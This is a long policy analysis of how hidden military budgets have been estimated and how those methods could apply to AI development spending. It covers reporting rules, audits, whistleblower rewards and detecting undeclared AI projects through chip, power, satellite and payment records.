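SIPRI's estimate almost exactly matches the later Soviet figure, but this doesn't prove that either was right, because the Soviet figure may have been incomplete. Harrison also examined a photocopied report, supposedly from a Soviet military commission, that someone sent unsolicited to the economist Peter Wiles in the early 1990s. Its figures are higher than all the others, but nobody has been able to authenticate it. Hardly anyone may ever have known the true figure. According to a Hoover Institution article, senior Russian military sources said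 that only four people in the Soviet Union had access to it.

Soviet officials had deceived foreign negotiators this way before. From 1931 to 1933 they falsified the published military budget to influence the Geneva disarmament talks, whose experts had great confidence in published accounts. They kept separate, accurate accounts for the Politburo.

### The critics and the CIA's defence

William T. Lee, a former CIA employee, and the economist Steven Rosefielde argued that the CIA's estimates were too low. They pointed out that a list of forces is never complete, and that outsiders couldn't check the secret prices behind the totals. They also accused the CIA of attributing too much of the rise in weapons prices to inflation, and so missing improvements in Soviet weapons. If a new tank costs 20 percent more than the old one, for example, analysts have to decide whether it is better or just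 more expensive. But Harrison compared their figures with the CIA's and found them fairly close.

Other critics thought the estimates were too high, especially in dollars. The CIA priced Soviet conscripts at American rates of pay. If a conscript cost his own government the equivalent of $2,000 a year and an American volunteer cost $20,000, a million conscripts would appear as $20 billion instead of $2 billion. A pay rise for American soldiers would also have increased the estimate of Soviet spending. The effect was large because operating costs, including pay, made up over 65 percent of the dollar total but only about 40 percent of the rouble total. Holzman argues in *Politics, Military Spending, and the National Welfare* that exaggerated estimates led the United States to spend $500 billion to $800 billion more than it needed to between 1979 and 1988.

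Becker, who assessed the CIA's method for Congress as an outsider, thought it probably missed some spending but saw little evidence that the shortfall was large. He considered the ratios of roubles to dollars its weakest point. Dollar prices tend to make Soviet forces look larger and rouble prices smaller, so he wanted the CIA to publish comparisons in both currencies.

The CIA did not claim great precision for its estimates. *Rubles* (1985), a set of CIA papers for the White House, warned that costs do not measure military capability and that general trends were more reliable than year-to-year changes. That caution was reasonable, although the CIA had recently missed a change in trend for years. The CIA made a stronger, practical argument in another memorandum, where it pointed out that only the building-block method could show how much went to a particular mission, such as nuclear forces.

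The main alternative was to look for military spending in Soviet economic statistics. Lee, for instance, took the total output of the machinery industry and subtracted everything that civilian users seemed to have received. If the industry produced 100 billion roubles' worth of machinery and civilians seemed to have received 85 billion, the estimate of military purchases would be 15 billion. But if civilians really received only 80 billion, military purchases were 20 billion. Overestimating the civilian figure by about 6 percent would therefore make the military estimate a quarter too low. The method also relies on the state to publish honest industrial statistics, and an archive document from 1937 shows that Soviet officials understood how such figures could reveal arms purchases.

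### How SIPRI corrects official budgets

SIPRI starts with what governments publish and adds military spending it finds in other sources. This is much cheaper than estimating spending by counting tanks, and it works reasonably well when a government is careless or evasive rather than determined to deceive. But SIPRI can only add amounts that somebody has recorded. It found that only 99 of the 175 countries with armed forces published even a basic breakdown of their military budgets for 2021. Government reporting to the UN is also patchy.

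Off-budget money is sometimes easy to find. Chile's Copper Law gave the armed forces 10 percent of the state copper company's export sales, and SIPRI could include the money because the company published the amounts it transferred.

Venezuela was harder. From 2006 it bought most of its weapons through FONDEN, a development fund financed largely by the central bank and the state oil company. SIPRI knew about the purchases, but the government published only FONDEN's overall totals, which also covered hospitals, power stations and schools. SIPRI's *Improving South American military expenditure data* describes what changed when a document that the finance minister had written for parliament became public. It listed military projects one by one as of the end of 2010:

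| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Allocated for 24 Sukhoi fighters from Russia | $2,167 million |
| Paid for them so far | $2,141 million |
| All military projects funded by FONDEN so far | $4.87 billion |
| Paid for those projects so far | $4.62 billion |
| FONDEN's military spending in 2010 alone | $682 million |

The last figure was 7.1 percent of what FONDEN provided that year, which supported the defence ministry's earlier claim that it received about 7 percent. Using related documents for 2006 to 2015, SIPRI estimated that Venezuela's military spending from 2006 to 2016 was on average 22 percent higher than SIPRI's database had shown. The correction ranged from 1 percent in some years to 43 percent in others, mostly because oil revenue rose and fell. Adding 22 percent to every year would therefore produce badly wrong figures for many of them.

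SIPRI planned to publish revised figures in 2018, twelve years after the purchases began. Even the itemised document included a $106 million line for "complementary" security agreements, with no description of what they were.

### What estimates of Russian spending now depend on

Russia hides the purpose of much of its spending but publishes the federal total. Analysts can subtract the open items to find the classified amount, then have to judge how much of it is military. Kluge (2026), in *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026*, does this for the first quarter of 2026. Of 12.8 trillion roubles in federal spending, 4.9 trillion was classified. He estimates from the budget law that 85 percent of classified spending is military, and puts total military spending at 5.9 trillion roubles.

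The assumed 85 percent share accounts for about 4.2 trillion of that total, or 70 percent. If the true share were 75 percent, the total would be about 5.4 trillion, and if it were 95 percent, 6.4 trillion. This error of about 8 percent either way is tolerable, provided that the published federal total is complete and has not been falsified.

SIPRI's estimates depend on the same increasingly opaque budget. SIPRI's *Preparing for a Fourth Year of War* put planned military spending for 2025 at 15.5 trillion roubles, despite "diminished budget transparency". A later SIPRI paper, *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026), put federal military spending in 2025 at about 16 trillion roubles, or 7.5 percent of GDP.

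This calculation would miss money outside the federal budget. Baev (2019), in *SIPRI says that Russia keeps cutting its military spending*, pointed to pooled "voluntary" contributions from rich individuals that paid for some Russian operations abroad. In 2025 Craig Kennedy, a researcher at Harvard, argued that the state had also pushed banks into lending arms companies more than $200 billion on easy terms since 2022. Other analysts dispute the amount, but subtracting one published budget line from another could not have revealed such lending.

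### China: hidden money or different prices?

The official Chinese defence budget for 2022 was 1.45 trillion yuan, or about $215 billion at that year's average exchange rate. SIPRI estimated spending at $292 billion, adding the paramilitary People's Armed Police, the coast guard, payments to retired soldiers, and military research and construction that appear under other headings. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, put the figure for the same year at $711 billion. She also adds spending outside the official budget, including on paramilitary forces and research, then adjusts the total for how much more the money buys in China.

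Most things cost less in China than in the United States, so a yuan buys more there than the exchange rate implies. Economists allow for this with a purchasing-power rate, which for the Chinese economy as a whole was about 4 yuan to the dollar in 2022, compared with a market rate of about 6.7. Applying it to SIPRI's total gives a rough idea of how much prices matter:

| Calculation for 2022 | Total | Increase |
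|---|---|---|
| Official budget at the market rate | $215 billion | – |
| SIPRI's total at the market rate | $292 billion | $77 billion |
| SIPRI's total at 4 yuan to the dollar | About $490 billion | About $200 billion |
| Eaglen's estimate | $711 billion | About $220 billion |

Price conversion accounts for almost half of the $419 billion gap between SIPRI's and Eaglen's estimates and involves no hidden money. The remaining $220 billion mixes extra spending with further assumptions about military prices, so it can't be read as a secret budget either. SIPRI's additions are worth $77 billion at the market exchange rate but would be worth about $130 billion at the purchasing-power rate, so the estimated size of the hidden part also depends on the conversion.

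Neither rate suits every kind of spending. The purchasing-power rate suits soldiers' pay, but China probably has no comparable price advantage in advanced jet engines or imported electronics. Baev notes that a rough purchasing-power adjustment would triple Russia's total. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's armed forces estimated that actual spending was 40 to 90 percent above the official budget, a wide range even for a government with spy satellites. Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, wants the US government to train economists to estimate China's spending as the CIA estimated the Soviet Union's, and to publish the results, which would at least let critics see which prices the analysts had used.

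### Applying the method to AI

Chips and data centres are the parts of AI development most like missiles and airfields, because they are expensive and countable, and large data centres are hard to hide. SemiAnalysis used a building-block method to estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost $1.6 billion, multiplying a number of chips by a price. Counting undeclared chips is a separate problem, but even a perfect count would leave a wide range of spending estimates.

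Suppose investigators know that a laboratory has 400,000 chips, which cost $30,000 each and last five years. The hardware cost $12 billion, or $2.4 billion for each year of use. If the laboratory uses a fifth of its computing for development and the rest for customers, the hardware adds $480 million a year to development spending. If it uses four-fifths for development, the hardware adds $1.92 billion. A $1 billion trigger lies between these two figures, and the investigators can't tell from the price of the chips which figure is correct. A 10 percent error in that price would matter much less than not knowing the share used for development.

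Experiments, algorithms and staff effort resemble the Soviet research that the CIA could not count. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not failed training runs or improved algorithms. Analysts could estimate spending from what a finished model would have cost an American laboratory to build. This would understate the spending if the other laboratory were less efficient, which was the mistake behind the 1976 revision, and overstate it if that laboratory had found a cheaper method.

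Converting currencies would be awkward too. A Chinese laboratory may pay its engineers much less than an American one does, but pay the world price or more for Nvidia chips. If it spends 4 billion yuan a year on chips and 1 billion on staff, its total is about $750 million at the market rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar and $1.25 billion at a purchasing-power rate of 4. The second figure would exceed a $1 billion trigger mainly because it assumes that chips, like staff, cost less in China. Using the market rate for the chips and the purchasing-power rate for the staff would be more sensible and gives about $850 million, but investigators could do that only if they knew how the laboratory divided its budget.

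## What reporting rules would bring affiliated and in-kind spending into view?

A reporting rule can reveal most affiliated and in-kind spending if it requires one company to report for its whole group, assigns a price to free resources, and requires the other party to each transaction to report too. Accountants, statisticians and tax authorities already use these methods, but none of the AI laws described earlier applies them to development spending. Even under such a rule, developers would still decide how to divide shared computing between research and serving customers, and comparing the two parties' reports would not reveal a payment that both left out.

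### Counting a whole project

Casper, Bailey and Schreier's seven principles are the fullest public proposal for counting the cost and compute of AI development. Under them, a developer would count its whole project and any stronger model whose output it trained on (DeepSeek, for example, trained on output from R1). Formal partners would count as one developer, and work done only to reduce risks to society would be exempt. Developers would have to file itemised reports, but could use documented estimates where exact figures are unavailable. Cost and compute would have separate triggers.

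Counting the whole project's spending includes the experiments that New York's first RAISE Act left out. But a project can span more than one calendar year. A developer that spends $700 million on a model in each of two years never passes an annual trigger of $1 billion, even though the project costs $1.4 billion. So a report would have to give both the year's spending and the project's total so far.

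The principle on partners can cover companies with no common owner. In the earlier example of a contractor that put $700 million of its own money into a client's model, neither company reached $1 billion. If the two count as partners, their combined spending is $1.6 billion, excluding the fee one paid the other. They could try to avoid being counted together by never calling themselves partners, so a statute should probably define partnership by what each side gets, such as a share of the model's profits or a right to use it.

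Separate reporting thresholds for spending and computing help because the two can be hidden in different ways. A laboratory that trains on donated chips may pay almost nothing for a very large run, while one that spends heavily on data and staff may use little computing. SB 1047 applied only to models that passed both of its thresholds, so a developer could avoid it by staying under either one. If passing one threshold is enough to require reporting, a developer has to stay under both to avoid it.

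Casper and colleagues' definition of development leaves out labour and hardware purchases. Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that research staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing several leading models. Leaving out labour also treats similar companies differently, because a developer would count what it pays an outside firm to prepare its data but not what it pays its own employees to do the same work.

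The case for leaving out hardware purchases is stronger. Chips last for years and serve many projects, so charging their full price to one model would overstate its cost. But the rule must then count the project's use of the chips as a cost. Otherwise, a developer that owns its chips would seem to spend little more on training than the price of electricity.

### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower count

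The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, recommends counting much less. It covers only compute, which it treats as a temporary proxy for what a model can do. It would leave out discarded versions of a model because the finished model does not explicitly include what they learned. It would also leave out recomputation, in which a developer saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, because this uses more operations without making the model more capable.

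Suppose a final training run takes 9 × 10^25 operations, recomputation adds 3 × 10^25, and two abandoned versions take 4 × 10^25 each. The chips perform 2 × 10^26 operations in total, but the developer would report only 9 × 10^25 and stay below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. The report would omit the other 55 percent of the operations, which also have to be paid for.

The Forum's approach is a reasonable way to judge one model's abilities, although developers do learn what works from abandoned versions. It is a poor way to measure spending. Two of the Forum's other recommendations would save work but reduce accuracy. Developers could use approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. They would also report only the best variant of each base model per period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be extremely expensive.

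Another gap concerns distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that current policies typically count only the small model's training. It cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities but needed only 3 percent of its training compute. A developer's annual total should include the larger model's full cost once, because adding that cost to every small model would count the same money several times.

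### Consolidation and related parties

Consolidation puts the duty to report on the parent company. Under international accounting standards, a company consolidates another if it has power over the other company, gains or loses from that company's performance, and can use its power to affect those gains or losses. Reporting that starts from audited group accounts would cover all three Aldine companies, but not a cloud company that has a 30 percent stake and no control.

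Companies already have to disclose many in-kind dealings with related parties in the notes to their accounts. The international standard on related parties, IAS 24, covers transfers of resources or services "regardless of whether a price is charged". US rules also require companies to describe transactions that carry no price. Related parties include investors with significant influence, which accountants normally presume when an investor holds 20 percent or more of the votes. Free computing from a cloud company with such a stake should therefore appear in a note, even though the two companies' accounts stay separate.

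Companies can combine many transactions into one figure in the related-party notes to their accounts, and they needn't say which model the computing was for. Most unlisted US companies don't publish accounts at all. An AI rule could require companies to list the same related parties in a confidential return, with the chip-hours for each transaction.

### Putting a price on free resources

US charities generally record donated goods at fair value, roughly the price they would fetch in a sale. Since 2021 they have also had to show these gifts on a separate line and explain how they valued them. SB 1047 would similarly have valued computing power at average cloud prices.

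Computing has several plausible market prices because large customers negotiate discounts. A cloud provider might list a chip at $4 an hour, charge large customers $2.50 and pay $1.50 to run it. A regulator could require developers to value computing at the average price the provider charged independent customers for the same chips that quarter. The provider's invoices would then support the figure, and the developer couldn't pick whichever price suited it.

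Universities already count resources that nobody reimbursed. According to AAU, an association of US research universities, colleges and universities spent $30.2 billion of their own funds on research in fiscal 2024. That includes more than $7 billion of overhead, such as laboratory upkeep, that research funders didn't cover. The laboratories were in use, but the overhead amount depends on a formula for dividing their costs among projects.

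### Defining the public sector by control

For governments, the most useful precedent is the IMF's manual on government finance statistics. It defines the public sector by who controls an organisation, not by whether its money passes through the budget. Control means the ability to determine an organisation's general policy. Statisticians look at who holds most of the votes, who can appoint or remove directors and senior managers, and whether the government has a special share with a veto. They also consider whether loan conditions or its position as the dominant customer give the government control.

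This definition would include China's state telecom companies and Saudi Arabia's Humain, even if they received nothing from the annual budget. It could also include a guidance fund in which a province holds 40 percent of the capital but appoints the managers. The dominant-customer test is harder to apply, because a private laboratory that earns 90 percent of its revenue from a defence ministry might be under public control or might just sell mostly to one customer.

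The IMF designed the definition for statistics, so no treaty requires countries to list every AI project it covers. But a control-based rule would stop a government from answering a question about AI spending with its budget alone. To give a false answer, the government would have to omit a named company or fund, which outsiders could then ask about.

### When payers and recipients both report

All the methods above still depend on the developer's own report. *FLOP around and find out* notes that compute thresholds also rely entirely on developers' self-reports. One remedy is to require payers and recipients to file separately. If a cloud provider reports giving a laboratory 100 million chip-hours and the laboratory reports receiving 20 million, the regulator can ask about the missing 80 million.

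Tax collection offers the best evidence that this works. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people misreport about 1 percent of their wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from. For income that nobody else reports, such as much of what small businesses earn, the figure is about 55 percent. Withholding explains part of the difference, but people still misreport only about 6 percent of income that others report without withholding tax, such as bank interest.

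US research statistics show how messy the comparison can be when the two reports weren't designed to match. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) asks federal agencies how much research they fund, and separately asks companies, universities and laboratories how much federal money they spend on research. The figures for 2014, in billions of dollars, come from NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018) and, for the research centres, from a 2016 memo by two of the agency's statisticians. The figure for the last group is the remainder.

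| Who did the research | Recipients reported | Agencies reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 26.6 | 50.2 | −23.7 |
| Federally funded research centres | 17.3 | 10.6 | +6.8 |
| Everyone else | 75.9 | 69.5 | +6.4 |
| Total | 119.8 | 130.3 | −10.5 |

The overall difference is only 8 percent because opposite errors partly cancel. Businesses reported about half of what agencies said they had given them, while the research centres reported 64 percent more than agencies did. A regulator who compared only the totals would miss most of the disagreement.

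### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

GAO's *Research and Development Funding* (2001) attributed a $5 billion gap between what agencies and recipients reported for 1998 mainly to comparing obligations with spending. Agencies reported the money they had promised, while recipients reported the money they had spent, sometimes years later. They also used different financial years and definitions of research. Statisticians filled in estimates for companies that hadn't answered, and these made up 16 percent of the 1998 total for federally funded research and 99 percent of the figure for the paper industry.

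Those explanations are sensible but incomplete. According to the National Science Board's *Tracking R&D Expenditures* (2018), converting the figures to a common calendar doesn't remove much of the gap, and several investigations have found no conclusive explanation. In the mid- to late 1980s recipients reported $3 billion to $4 billion more than agencies did, but by 2007 they reported almost $21 billion less.

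More recent figures suggest that a single programme can cause a large mismatch between the funding agencies report and the funding recipients report. In constant 2017 dollars, NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* puts agencies' research funding at $173.8 billion in fiscal 2021, while NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* puts the amount recipients reported at $133.7 billion for calendar 2021. The $40 billion gap had shrunk to about $7 billion by 2024.

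Much of the 2021 gap probably came from BARDA, a health agency that paid for pandemic medicines and vaccines. It reported $33.9 billion of research obligations in fiscal 2021 and $1.5 billion in 2024. American businesses together reported about $24 billion of federally funded research in 2021, at that year's prices. Perhaps vaccine makers treated part of BARDA's money as payment for a product. An AI company could do the same with a large government contract without either side reporting dishonestly.

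### What matching revealed laboratory by laboratory

Comparing the reports for each research centre is more informative. *Current status of differences* (Britt and Yamaner, 2016) does this for fiscal 2014, and an earlier memo by Britt and Yamaner explains some of the gaps for 2012. The Energy Department gave Los Alamos $1.9 billion in 2012 but classed only $1 billion of it as research, because its narrower definition excluded work such as security and nuclear non-proliferation. The laboratory counted nearly everything it did as research and reported $2 billion.

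Some recipients' reports were inconsistent from year to year. The Aerospace research centre reported $1.4 million of federally funded research in 2012 and $836 million in 2014, although its total budget had fallen slightly, almost certainly because it had changed what it counted as research. Other discrepancies arose because agencies had coded payments wrongly, or because one agency's money had reached a laboratory through another agency.

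The comparison also found possible signs of secret work. Two defence centres, Lincoln Laboratory and the National Security Engineering Center, reported about $1.35 billion more in 2012 than agencies said they had given them. The Pentagon's respondent thought the difference might be "black box" research, which the department included in its overall total without naming the recipients. The difference is larger than the $1 billion trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law.

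The Center for Communications and Computing, which works for the National Security Agency (NSA), reported $63 million in 2014, while the agencies reported $2 million for it. The figures probably differ because NCSES's current survey of agencies leaves out the NSA and the CIA. Recipients' reports can therefore reveal spending that is missing from the agencies' reports. Governments would notice this, and would probably exempt secret contractors from any public scheme that matched the two.

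Britt and Yamaner recommended asking each research centre how much it received from each agency. Matching the two sides' reports works far better when the form identifies the other party. In fiscal 2023, according to NCSES, US universities reported spending $5.3 billion they had received from one another and passing on $5.2 billion, a difference of about 2 percent. The same money appears in both universities' returns, so statisticians have to remove the double count from the national total. NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) describes doing this institution by institution.

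An AI spending return would need to use one definition of development and one accounting period, and to name each payer and recipient. Both sides should report cash payments and chip-hours as they occur, not when they are promised. Even then, two companies under one owner could both leave out the same transfer, and a foreign supplier might not have to file.

### A model report

Calder Holdings, the parent of a hypothetical group called Calder, rents a data centre from outside investors and fills it with its own chips. In one year the centre costs the parent $600 million: $240 million in rent, $300 million in wear on the chips and $60 million in electricity. According to its logs, 60 percent of the chip-hours went to AI development and the rest to customers.

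The subsidiary that builds the model, Calder Labs, spends $300 million on staff and $70 million on data, and pays its parent $350 million for machine time. It deducts a $100 million state grant from these costs, as accounting rules can allow, so its accounts show research expense of $620 million. A formal partner, Wren Cloud, contributes 100 million chip-hours and $90 million worth of its own engineers' time.

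| Line in the report | Amount | Who else should report it |
|---|---|---|
| Research expense in Calder Labs' accounts | $620 million | Nobody |
| Add back the state grant | +$100 million | The state |
| Remove the parent's charge for machine time | −$350 million | Calder Holdings |
| Add the development share of the data centre's cost | +$360 million | The centre's owners, for the rent |
| Add Wren's free computing, at $2.50 a chip-hour | +$250 million | Wren |
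| Add Wren's engineers | +$90 million | Wren |
| Remove computing used only to reduce risks to society | −$30 million | Nobody |
| **AI development spending** | **$1,040 million** | |

The final total is two-thirds higher than the figure in Calder Labs' accounts, and it exceeds a $1 billion trigger. The grant is added back only because Calder Labs had subtracted it from costs the group actually paid, so it is not extra spending. If Calder Labs had recorded the grant as income instead, the adjustment would be zero.

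Replacing the parent's charge with the parent's actual cost prevents the group from choosing its own internal price. The League of Nations' committee wanted the same for state arms factories. The report leaves out what the investors paid to build the data centre, because the rent already covers it over time. A note below the total should list the remaining years of rent, so that a regulator can see the commitment without adding it to this year's spending.

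Any of three judgements could bring Calder back under the trigger. Its total would be $990 million if it valued each chip-hour at $2, $980 million if it attributed half of the data centre's time to development instead of 60 percent, and $990 million if it classed $80 million of computing as safety work. The regulator can use the matching returns to confirm the rent, the grant and the number of donated hours, but not the 60 percent share or the safety exemption. It should ask for chip logs and project descriptions for those two lines first.

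Casper and colleagues' definition excludes labour, so the same project would come to $650 million. A law that used this definition would need a much lower spending threshold to cover the same developers.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor could check the Calder report against the group's accounts, ask Wren directly how much computing it had supplied, and test whether the chip logs support the 60 percent figure. Financial auditors already do similar work, but they are less used to judging whether an experiment was safety research, so they would need help from engineers.

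The records may also be poor. CSET notes that without a standard for compute accounting, companies measure compute differently, and sometimes so do divisions of the same company. An auditor can't verify a 60 percent share if one team counts reserved chips and another counts only chips in use.

An ordinary financial audit wouldn't be enough to verify a company's reported AI spending, because auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. If the threshold for such errors were $200 million at a very large company, auditors might disregard a $150 million error in its AI research spending, even though that error could determine whether a spending trigger applied. The law would need to require a separate audit opinion on the AI return, with a smaller permitted error near the trigger.

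The outside audits that six companies promised the White House do not fill this gap, because none of the commitments concerns spending. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month "to monitor model safety". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the underlying accord, which asks auditors to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". These controls concern matters such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and models that enter computer systems they shouldn't.

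A safety auditor might still come across an undeclared training run, since the controls are supposed to cover training as well as deployment. But nobody would have to work out what it cost. The commitments are voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

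Later laws could add spending checks to outside audits of AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that California has new laws on validating AI auditors, that Illinois requires safety audits, and that Congress is considering third-party evaluation in its FRONTIER Act. If outside auditors will be in these companies anyway, adding accountants to check a spending return would cost less than starting a separate inspection.

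### Penalties and whistleblowers

Fines have to be large relative to what a developer gains by hiding money. If a company saves $20 million by avoiding a law and has a one in ten chance of being caught, any fine below $200 million leaves it better off on average. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A fine set as a share of the undeclared amount would grow with the amount hidden. At 25 percent, a developer that hid $1.2 billion would be fined $300 million.

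Personal liability may matter more to the people who sign the return. Under US law, an executive of a listed company who wilfully certifies a false financial report can face up to 20 years in prison. Extending a similar duty to AI returns would at least make a chief financial officer ask who paid for the computing, though it would not capture spending that the rules allow companies to leave out.

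Employees and contractors are often the only people who know that two projects are really one. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes a safety researcher much better than an accountant. California's general employment law protects other employees who report a breach of the law, so an accountant would have some protection if the company broke a legal duty to report its spending, but such a duty would first have to exist.

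A spending rule should expressly protect finance staff, contractors and employees of partner companies who report false returns, and it could also pay them. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million, so a $300 million fine would yield $30 million to $90 million. Such rewards would attract some weak claims but would make it risky for a company to involve many people in a false return. People who work on classified projects would need a different route, normally through an inspector general or the intelligence committees, and the public might never learn what they reported.

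### Confidential filing, cost and trade secrets

A competitor could work out from Calder's itemised return how the group divides its money between staff, data and computing, and what it pays for a chip-hour. Companies have a fair claim to keep such details private, and they would probably fill in a public form as vaguely as the law allowed.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a national register of advanced models that could be adapted to cover spending. Developers would tell the government how much compute and data they had used and what they knew about a model's risks. These disclosures would be confidential, which Hadfield compares to the treatment of tax returns. Developers would face penalties for fraud or incomplete answers, as would commercial buyers who failed to check that a model was registered.

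Under a spending rule, suppliers would make the equivalent check, because a secret project may have no customers but still needs computing. Before providing more than a set amount, a cloud company would confirm that the developer had filed a return. If returns were confidential, journalists and researchers couldn't test the figures. Publishing the list of entities covered, the total within a broad range and the auditor's opinion would give them some information without revealing Calder's prices.

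Companies must also trust the government that holds their returns to keep them confidential. That government may be a laboratory's customer or run a competing project, and foreign companies would have particular reason to worry. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute has an advantage here because it costs little to calculate and outsiders might be able to verify it without seeing sensitive information. A regulator could therefore ask every developer near the threshold to report its compute, and demand itemised costs only when the two triggers seem to conflict.

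Filing should cost the largest developers little, since they already keep group accounts and track their chips closely. If preparing and auditing a return cost $2 million, that would be 0.2 percent of a $1 billion budget but 4 percent of a $50 million one. A short declaration would be enough for small firms if it listed their owners, affiliates and partners. Without that list, Calder Labs could present itself as a $620 million company and avoid the longer form.

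## Can chips, electricity and money trails reveal an undeclared AI project?

A hidden $1 billion AI project at a single site would probably show up in satellite images, although an analyst might mistake it for an ordinary data centre. A $100 million project might not stand out. To find smaller or scattered projects, investigators need records of chips and payments, or people willing to talk. Even then, they are more likely to learn that a project exists than what it cost.

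### What each trail records

| Source | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and custody records | Who bought a chip and, if owners must report transfers, who holds it now | Unreported resales, theft, and chips sold before reporting began |
| Electricity and grid records | A large, steady load at one address | Sites that generate their own power, and the purpose of the load |
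| Satellite images | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Small or disguised sites, and what the machines inside do |
| Customs data | The declared contents, value and recipient of a shipment | Chips made at home, smuggled goods and false descriptions |
| Cloud customer records | The account, the chip-hours and the payment | The real customer behind a front company, and the provider's own use |
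| Hiring records | Specialists who change employer | Staff who stay in their old jobs, and research done by AI systems |
| Financial intelligence | Payments to suppliers, builders and power companies | Free transfers, and payments inside a state that controls its banks |

Chip records are the most promising of these, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that produce them. They would rather track each chip from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, which they think a state could hide too easily. For chips already in use, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting the past few years' sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei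 and server makers such as Dell.

Public knowledge of where existing chips are is patchy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site has to be before each detection method fails, using counts by Epoch AI. Epoch has placed only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips in a particular building, though it looked only for large data centres. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

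Customs data are weaker evidence because they depend on what the shipper wrote. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, partly by describing them falsely on shipping papers. Purchasing documents can sometimes show what customs forms don't. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), a report by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in regional government documents about data centres in Xinjiang, in western China. This method works only as long as officials leave such documents accessible.

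Cloud records matter because outsiders may know a lot about a data centre but not who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates the power, cost and computing capacity of a large data centre in Nebraska, but marks its guess at the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

Hiring is a useful signal for now because few people can do this work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands. The signal will weaken as AI systems do more of the research, since anyone can copy them and they are much harder to detect than people.

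Financial intelligence means tracing payments and purchases, mostly through records that banks and suppliers keep anyway. Suppose a ministry gives $1 billion to a front company, which spends it on servers, a building and a grid connection. The bank has a record of the transfers, the server maker has an invoice, the builder has a contract and the power company has an application. An investigator who finds one of these can look for the others. Unlike comparing the payer's report with the recipient's, tracing doesn't depend on either side filing one.

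Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that private companies in market economies could not easily hide hardware purchases worth millions or billions of dollars. Splitting an order into small parts might not help them much, because bank investigators already look for customers who divide payments to stay below reporting limits. The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogy, and Rahman does not extend it to states. A government may own the bank, the builder and the power company. Front companies can also mislead investigators who do see the payments, as they did in the Iran–Contra affair.

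### What $1 billion of hidden hardware looks like

Rahman prices an H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a unit of computing power, at $25,000. Putting it in a server multiplies the cost by 1.64, and connecting the servers into a cluster multiplies it by another 1.23, for a total of about $50,400 per chip. For electricity, Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kilowatt per chip, while Scher and Thiergart's figures imply up to 1.3. The Omaha data centre provides a second way to convert money into computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the centre cost $9.0 billion, supplies 237 megawatts (MW) to its computing equipment and has as much computing power as 199,000 H100s.

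| | $1 billion | $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at Rahman's prices | 19,800 | 2,000 |
| Power they need | 20–26 MW | 2.0–2.6 MW |
| H100-equivalents at Omaha's average cost | 22,100 | 2,200 |
| Power at Omaha's average cost | 26 MW | 2.6 MW |

The larger project would use about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes. If the whole $1 billion were spent on current hardware for an existing building, Epoch AI's typical price of $30 billion per gigawatt would imply 33 MW. The Omaha figures are not a fully independent check on cost. Epoch AI's 2028 projection for the same site is also $38 million per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch AI calculates the cost from the power.

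The best test of satellite detection that Koopmanschap and Barten cite is small. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. On that evidence, it would recognise the $1 billion site and miss the $100 million one.

Large data centres are easier to spot than small ones mostly because of their cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW, and a 10 MW data centre can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled machines as a hospital, hotel or supermarket,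 and a hundred chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

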